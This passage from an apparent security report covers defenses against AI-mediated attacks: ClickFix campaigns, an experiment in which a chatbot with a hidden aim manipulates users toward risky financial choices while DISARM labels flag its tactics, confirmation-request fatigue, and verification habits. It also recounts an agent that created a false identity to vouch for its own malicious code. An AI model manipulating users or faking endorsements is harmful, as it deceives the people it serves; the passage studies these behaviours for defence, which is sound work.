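Attackers also change the program they send people to. SecurityWeek's *ClickFix Attack Uses Windows Terminal to Evade Detection* reports on a campaign, discovered by Microsoft, that had victims open Windows Terminal instead of the Run box. Disabling only the Run box would not have stopped it. A check made when someone copies a command doesn't depend on where they will paste it, but it covers only text copied in the browser that runs the check.

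### Labels on a chatbot's manipulation

The October 2026 experiment by Smith and colleagues tested warnings about a manipulative AI. Each of the 488 participants chose a topic, such as managing money, from a short list and asked a chatbot for advice on it. The chatbot had a hidden harmful aim, such as pushing the person towards high-risk financial decisions. Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how true they found a statement that matched this aim.

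Half of the participants used an ordinary chat window, and the others used an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM showed a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply named the kind of pressure (emotional, cognitive or social). Participants could open the reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, with an explanation of how it might affect them and what it might be meant to achieve.

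| Average result | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Movement towards the chatbot's aim (points out of 100) | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| Increase in confidence (points out of 100) | 11.2 | 10.7 |
| Trust that the chatbot had good intentions (rating) | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| Advice seen as biased (rating) | 4.30 | 5.55 |

DISARM's labels reduced how far people's beliefs moved by 12 points, or 78%, but in the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and "Sponsored" labels made little difference to what people chose. One plausible reason for the difference is that DISARM showed people the exact phrase and explained how it worked, while a "Sponsored" label shows only that someone has paid. But the e-book experiment measured choices and DISARM measured beliefs, which may be easier to protect. In the DISARM experiment, people's intention to act on the advice also fell less than their opinion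 of the chatbot's ethics.

People who saw the labels also trusted the chatbot less. They rated it as less ethical, reliable, sincere and capable, and its advice as less accurate and helpful. This chatbot deserved the lower ratings, but labels would do harm if they also reduced trust in honest assistants. After the researchers revealed the chatbot's aim, trust in AI in general had fallen in both groups, and the belief that AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell further among people who had seen the labels.

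The experiment had no honest chatbot for comparison, so we can't tell whether the labels help people separate good advice from bad or would make them resist any labelled advice. The chatbot was probably easier to resist than a real attacker's would be, because it had instructions to back off when a participant objected. Participants also spoke to it only once, so they had no time to get used to the labels, which probably made it easier to resist too.

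The biggest obstacle to using DISARM in practice is that the labels came from the chatbot. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote a plan naming the tactic it would use, and the interface displayed that information. An attacker who has hijacked an assistant won't provide such a plan. The researchers tried having a separate language model identify the tactics from the text alone, but its agreement with two human judges was close to chance. The judges agreed only moderately with each other, so the task may be hard for anyone.

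Even with accurate labels, participants didn't resist in 40.5% of their messages. When they did resist, they mostly argued with the advice or asked for something more specific. They challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6% of messages. Smith and colleagues worry that such an interface could become a "protective honeypot", which warns people but also makes it seem safe to keep talking. They recommend making it easy to leave, for example by switching to another assistant.

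### Confirmation requests

A confirmation request, such as one that appears before an agent sends an email, protects the user only if it accurately shows what will happen and the user reads it. The studies of training, warnings and labels didn't measure how often people approve such requests.

An overall approval rate would reveal little about safety anyway. Let f be the share of requests that are harmful, g the share of harmless requests that the user approves, and h the share of harmful ones that the user approves. The overall approval rate A is:

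A = (1 − f) × g + f × h

Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful and that the user approves 99% of the harmless ones. The overall approval rate is then 98.99% if the user catches every harmful request and 99.00% if the user catches none. A company therefore can't tell from its approval rate whether users are catching attacks. To measure the share they catch, it would have to mix harmless imitations of attacks into the real requests, as employers do when they send staff fake phishing emails.

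The same example shows why attention fades. If it takes ten seconds to read a request properly, the user spends about 28 hours reading for each harmful one. Someone who approves everything without looking saves that time and is right 9,999 times out of 10,000. That may be a reasonable way to use their own time, but one wrong approval could harm their employer far more than losing 28 hours of work would.

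The closest evidence suggests that people click through confirmation requests. Hospital employees closed most of the training pages within seconds. In the study of compromised agents, people usually dismissed the interrupting alert and still reported nothing unusual. Neither case is quite the same as approving an action, but in both, people dismissed a message that interrupted their work.

This is a strong argument for asking users less often. OpenAI's check on web addresses does so by involving the user only when an address isn't on the public record. Limiting what an agent can do reduces the number of requests further, since an agent that can't make payments never has to ask about one. The remaining requests can then be about the few actions that are hard to undo, which are worth ten seconds of reading.

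### Habits that don't depend on spotting the attack

Some habits protect people even when an attack looks completely legitimate. None of the trials above tested these habits, so they have less formal evidence than training does, but real incidents show how they work.

One defense is to check a warning through a second channel. Malwarebytes' *These convincing copyright notices are designed to steal Google logins* (2026) advises software developers who receive a warning about their browser extension to ignore the link and open their Chrome developer dashboard directly. If the warning is real, it should appear there too. Similarly, someone whose AI summary contains a password alert can open their account settings instead of calling the number in the summary.

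The second channel has to be one the attacker doesn't control. In the July 2026 incident, the agent created a second false identity to vouch for its malicious code, so a maintainer who looked for another opinion in the same discussion could have gotten it from the same agent.

Testing unknown code in isolation means running it on a computer or virtual machine that holds nothing valuable. A GitHub user exposed the code in that incident this way, and the warning reached the maintainer in time. The user didn't have to judge whether the contributor was honest. A clean result doesn't prove the code is safe, because malicious software can behave differently when it detects a test.

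A firm rule can also replace a difficult judgement. The Azerbaijani government's *Warning issued on ClickFix attacks distributed through fake verification pages* points out that genuine services never ask people to run a command to prove they are human. Anyone who remembers this can leave a fake CAPTCHA page without judging how real it looks. The rule doesn't help someone who has looked up instructions and expects them to include a command.

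Passkeys and hardware security keys reduce the damage when people fail to notice an attack. Malwarebytes notes that they make a stolen password much less useful. They don't stop a program that the user has already installed from copying files.

Reporting is the habit with the best data. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, staff reported 5.62% of the simulated messages. If people reported independently, the chance that at least one person would report a message would be 69% with 20 recipients and 99.7% with 100. The true chance is lower, because reports come largely from the same people. Staff who had reported one message reported the next 43% of the time, compared with 4% for everyone else.

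A single report may be enough for the IT department to delete the message for everyone else, but only if the report arrives early and someone acts on it quickly. Reporting gives little protection to someone who is the only target.
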